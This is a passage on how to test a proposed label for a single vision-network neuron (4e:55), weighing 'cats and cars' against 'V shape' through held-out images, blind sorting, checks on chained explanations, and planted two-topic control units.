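Anyone who looks at two groups of pictures for long enough will find something they share. Cats and car fronts, for example, both have a pair of shiny round spots side by side, so "two bright spots" would have been a good guess for neuron 4e:55. A label's fit to the examples used to choose it is therefore weak evidence for it. The label has to correctly predict results that the labeller didn't use when choosing it.

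For the V-shape label, the useful images are those on which it disagrees with the old label, "cats and cars". Sorting images by both labels gives four groups:

| | V-shaped | Not V-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | cat's face, car front at an angle | curled-up cat, rounded car from the side |
| Neither | pool-table corner, bullet train, flame | snail's shell |

Both labels predict firing in the top left and silence in the bottom right, so neither of those groups can separate them. The pool-table corner, the bullet train and the flame do separate them, and the neuron fires on all three, which is evidence for the V shape. The inhibition by round shapes is stronger evidence, since "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a snail's shell to inhibit the neuron rather than have no effect. The "two bright spots" label also fails, because a dobermann's face has two eyes and a pool table has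 none.

The examples in press accounts of the essay don't include cats and cars without a V. If a curled-up cat fires the neuron, "V shape" is at best half of the label. The accounts also don't specify whether Cammarata predicted that the pool table and the train would activate the neuron or found them among images that already did. A successful prediction would be much stronger evidence for the V-shape label. He revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature they have in common. The revision leaves open whether a plain V fires the neuron as strongly as a cat's face does.

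The dobermann shows how a loose label can be reinterpreted to fit the results. A dobermann's head is a long wedge, and a judge who hadn't seen the activations might well count it as V-shaped. The neuron's failure to fire would then count against the label. If people can decide afterwards that the head isn't really a V, no result can count against the label. Somebody should sort the images without seeing the activations, as Cammarata did for the curve detectors. The "cat legs" in the 2020 description should be judged the same way. Two legs might make an upside-down V, but then whoever writes the label has to specify whether direction matters.

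Chains need an extra check, because a long enough chain can connect any two things. "Do it yourself" could lead to home repairs, then to ladders, then to fire engines. The "iy" neuron is convincing because its chain has only one middle link, which also fires the neuron. A labeller who proposes a chain should show that every link fires the neuron and that the links appeared in order during training. Retraining the network from a new random start would also help, because arbitrary groupings should change between runs, while many groupings of related things should reappear.

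Researchers could also measure how often the same labeller finds a unifying label where none exists. They could build units that each respond to either of two randomly chosen topics, as Schwettmann and colleagues did for 60 of their test functions, and mix them with real neurons without telling the labeller which are which. The labeller should report two meanings for each built unit. If an agent or a person reports a single underlying concept for half of the built units, and those concepts pass the usual tests, the 90% figure should be revised down substantially.

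An easy-to-run experiment that already worked on the curve detectors in the same network would settle the label for neuron 4e:55. It would measure the neuron's response to drawings of plain V's at many angles, widths and orientations, the same drawings with the point rounded off, and photographs of cats and cars with and without the shape. If the response to the drawings rises and falls with the sharpness of the point and comes close to the response to a cat's face, the label should be "V shape". If the drawings barely activate the neuron, a better label would be "pointed fronts of things, especially cats and cars".
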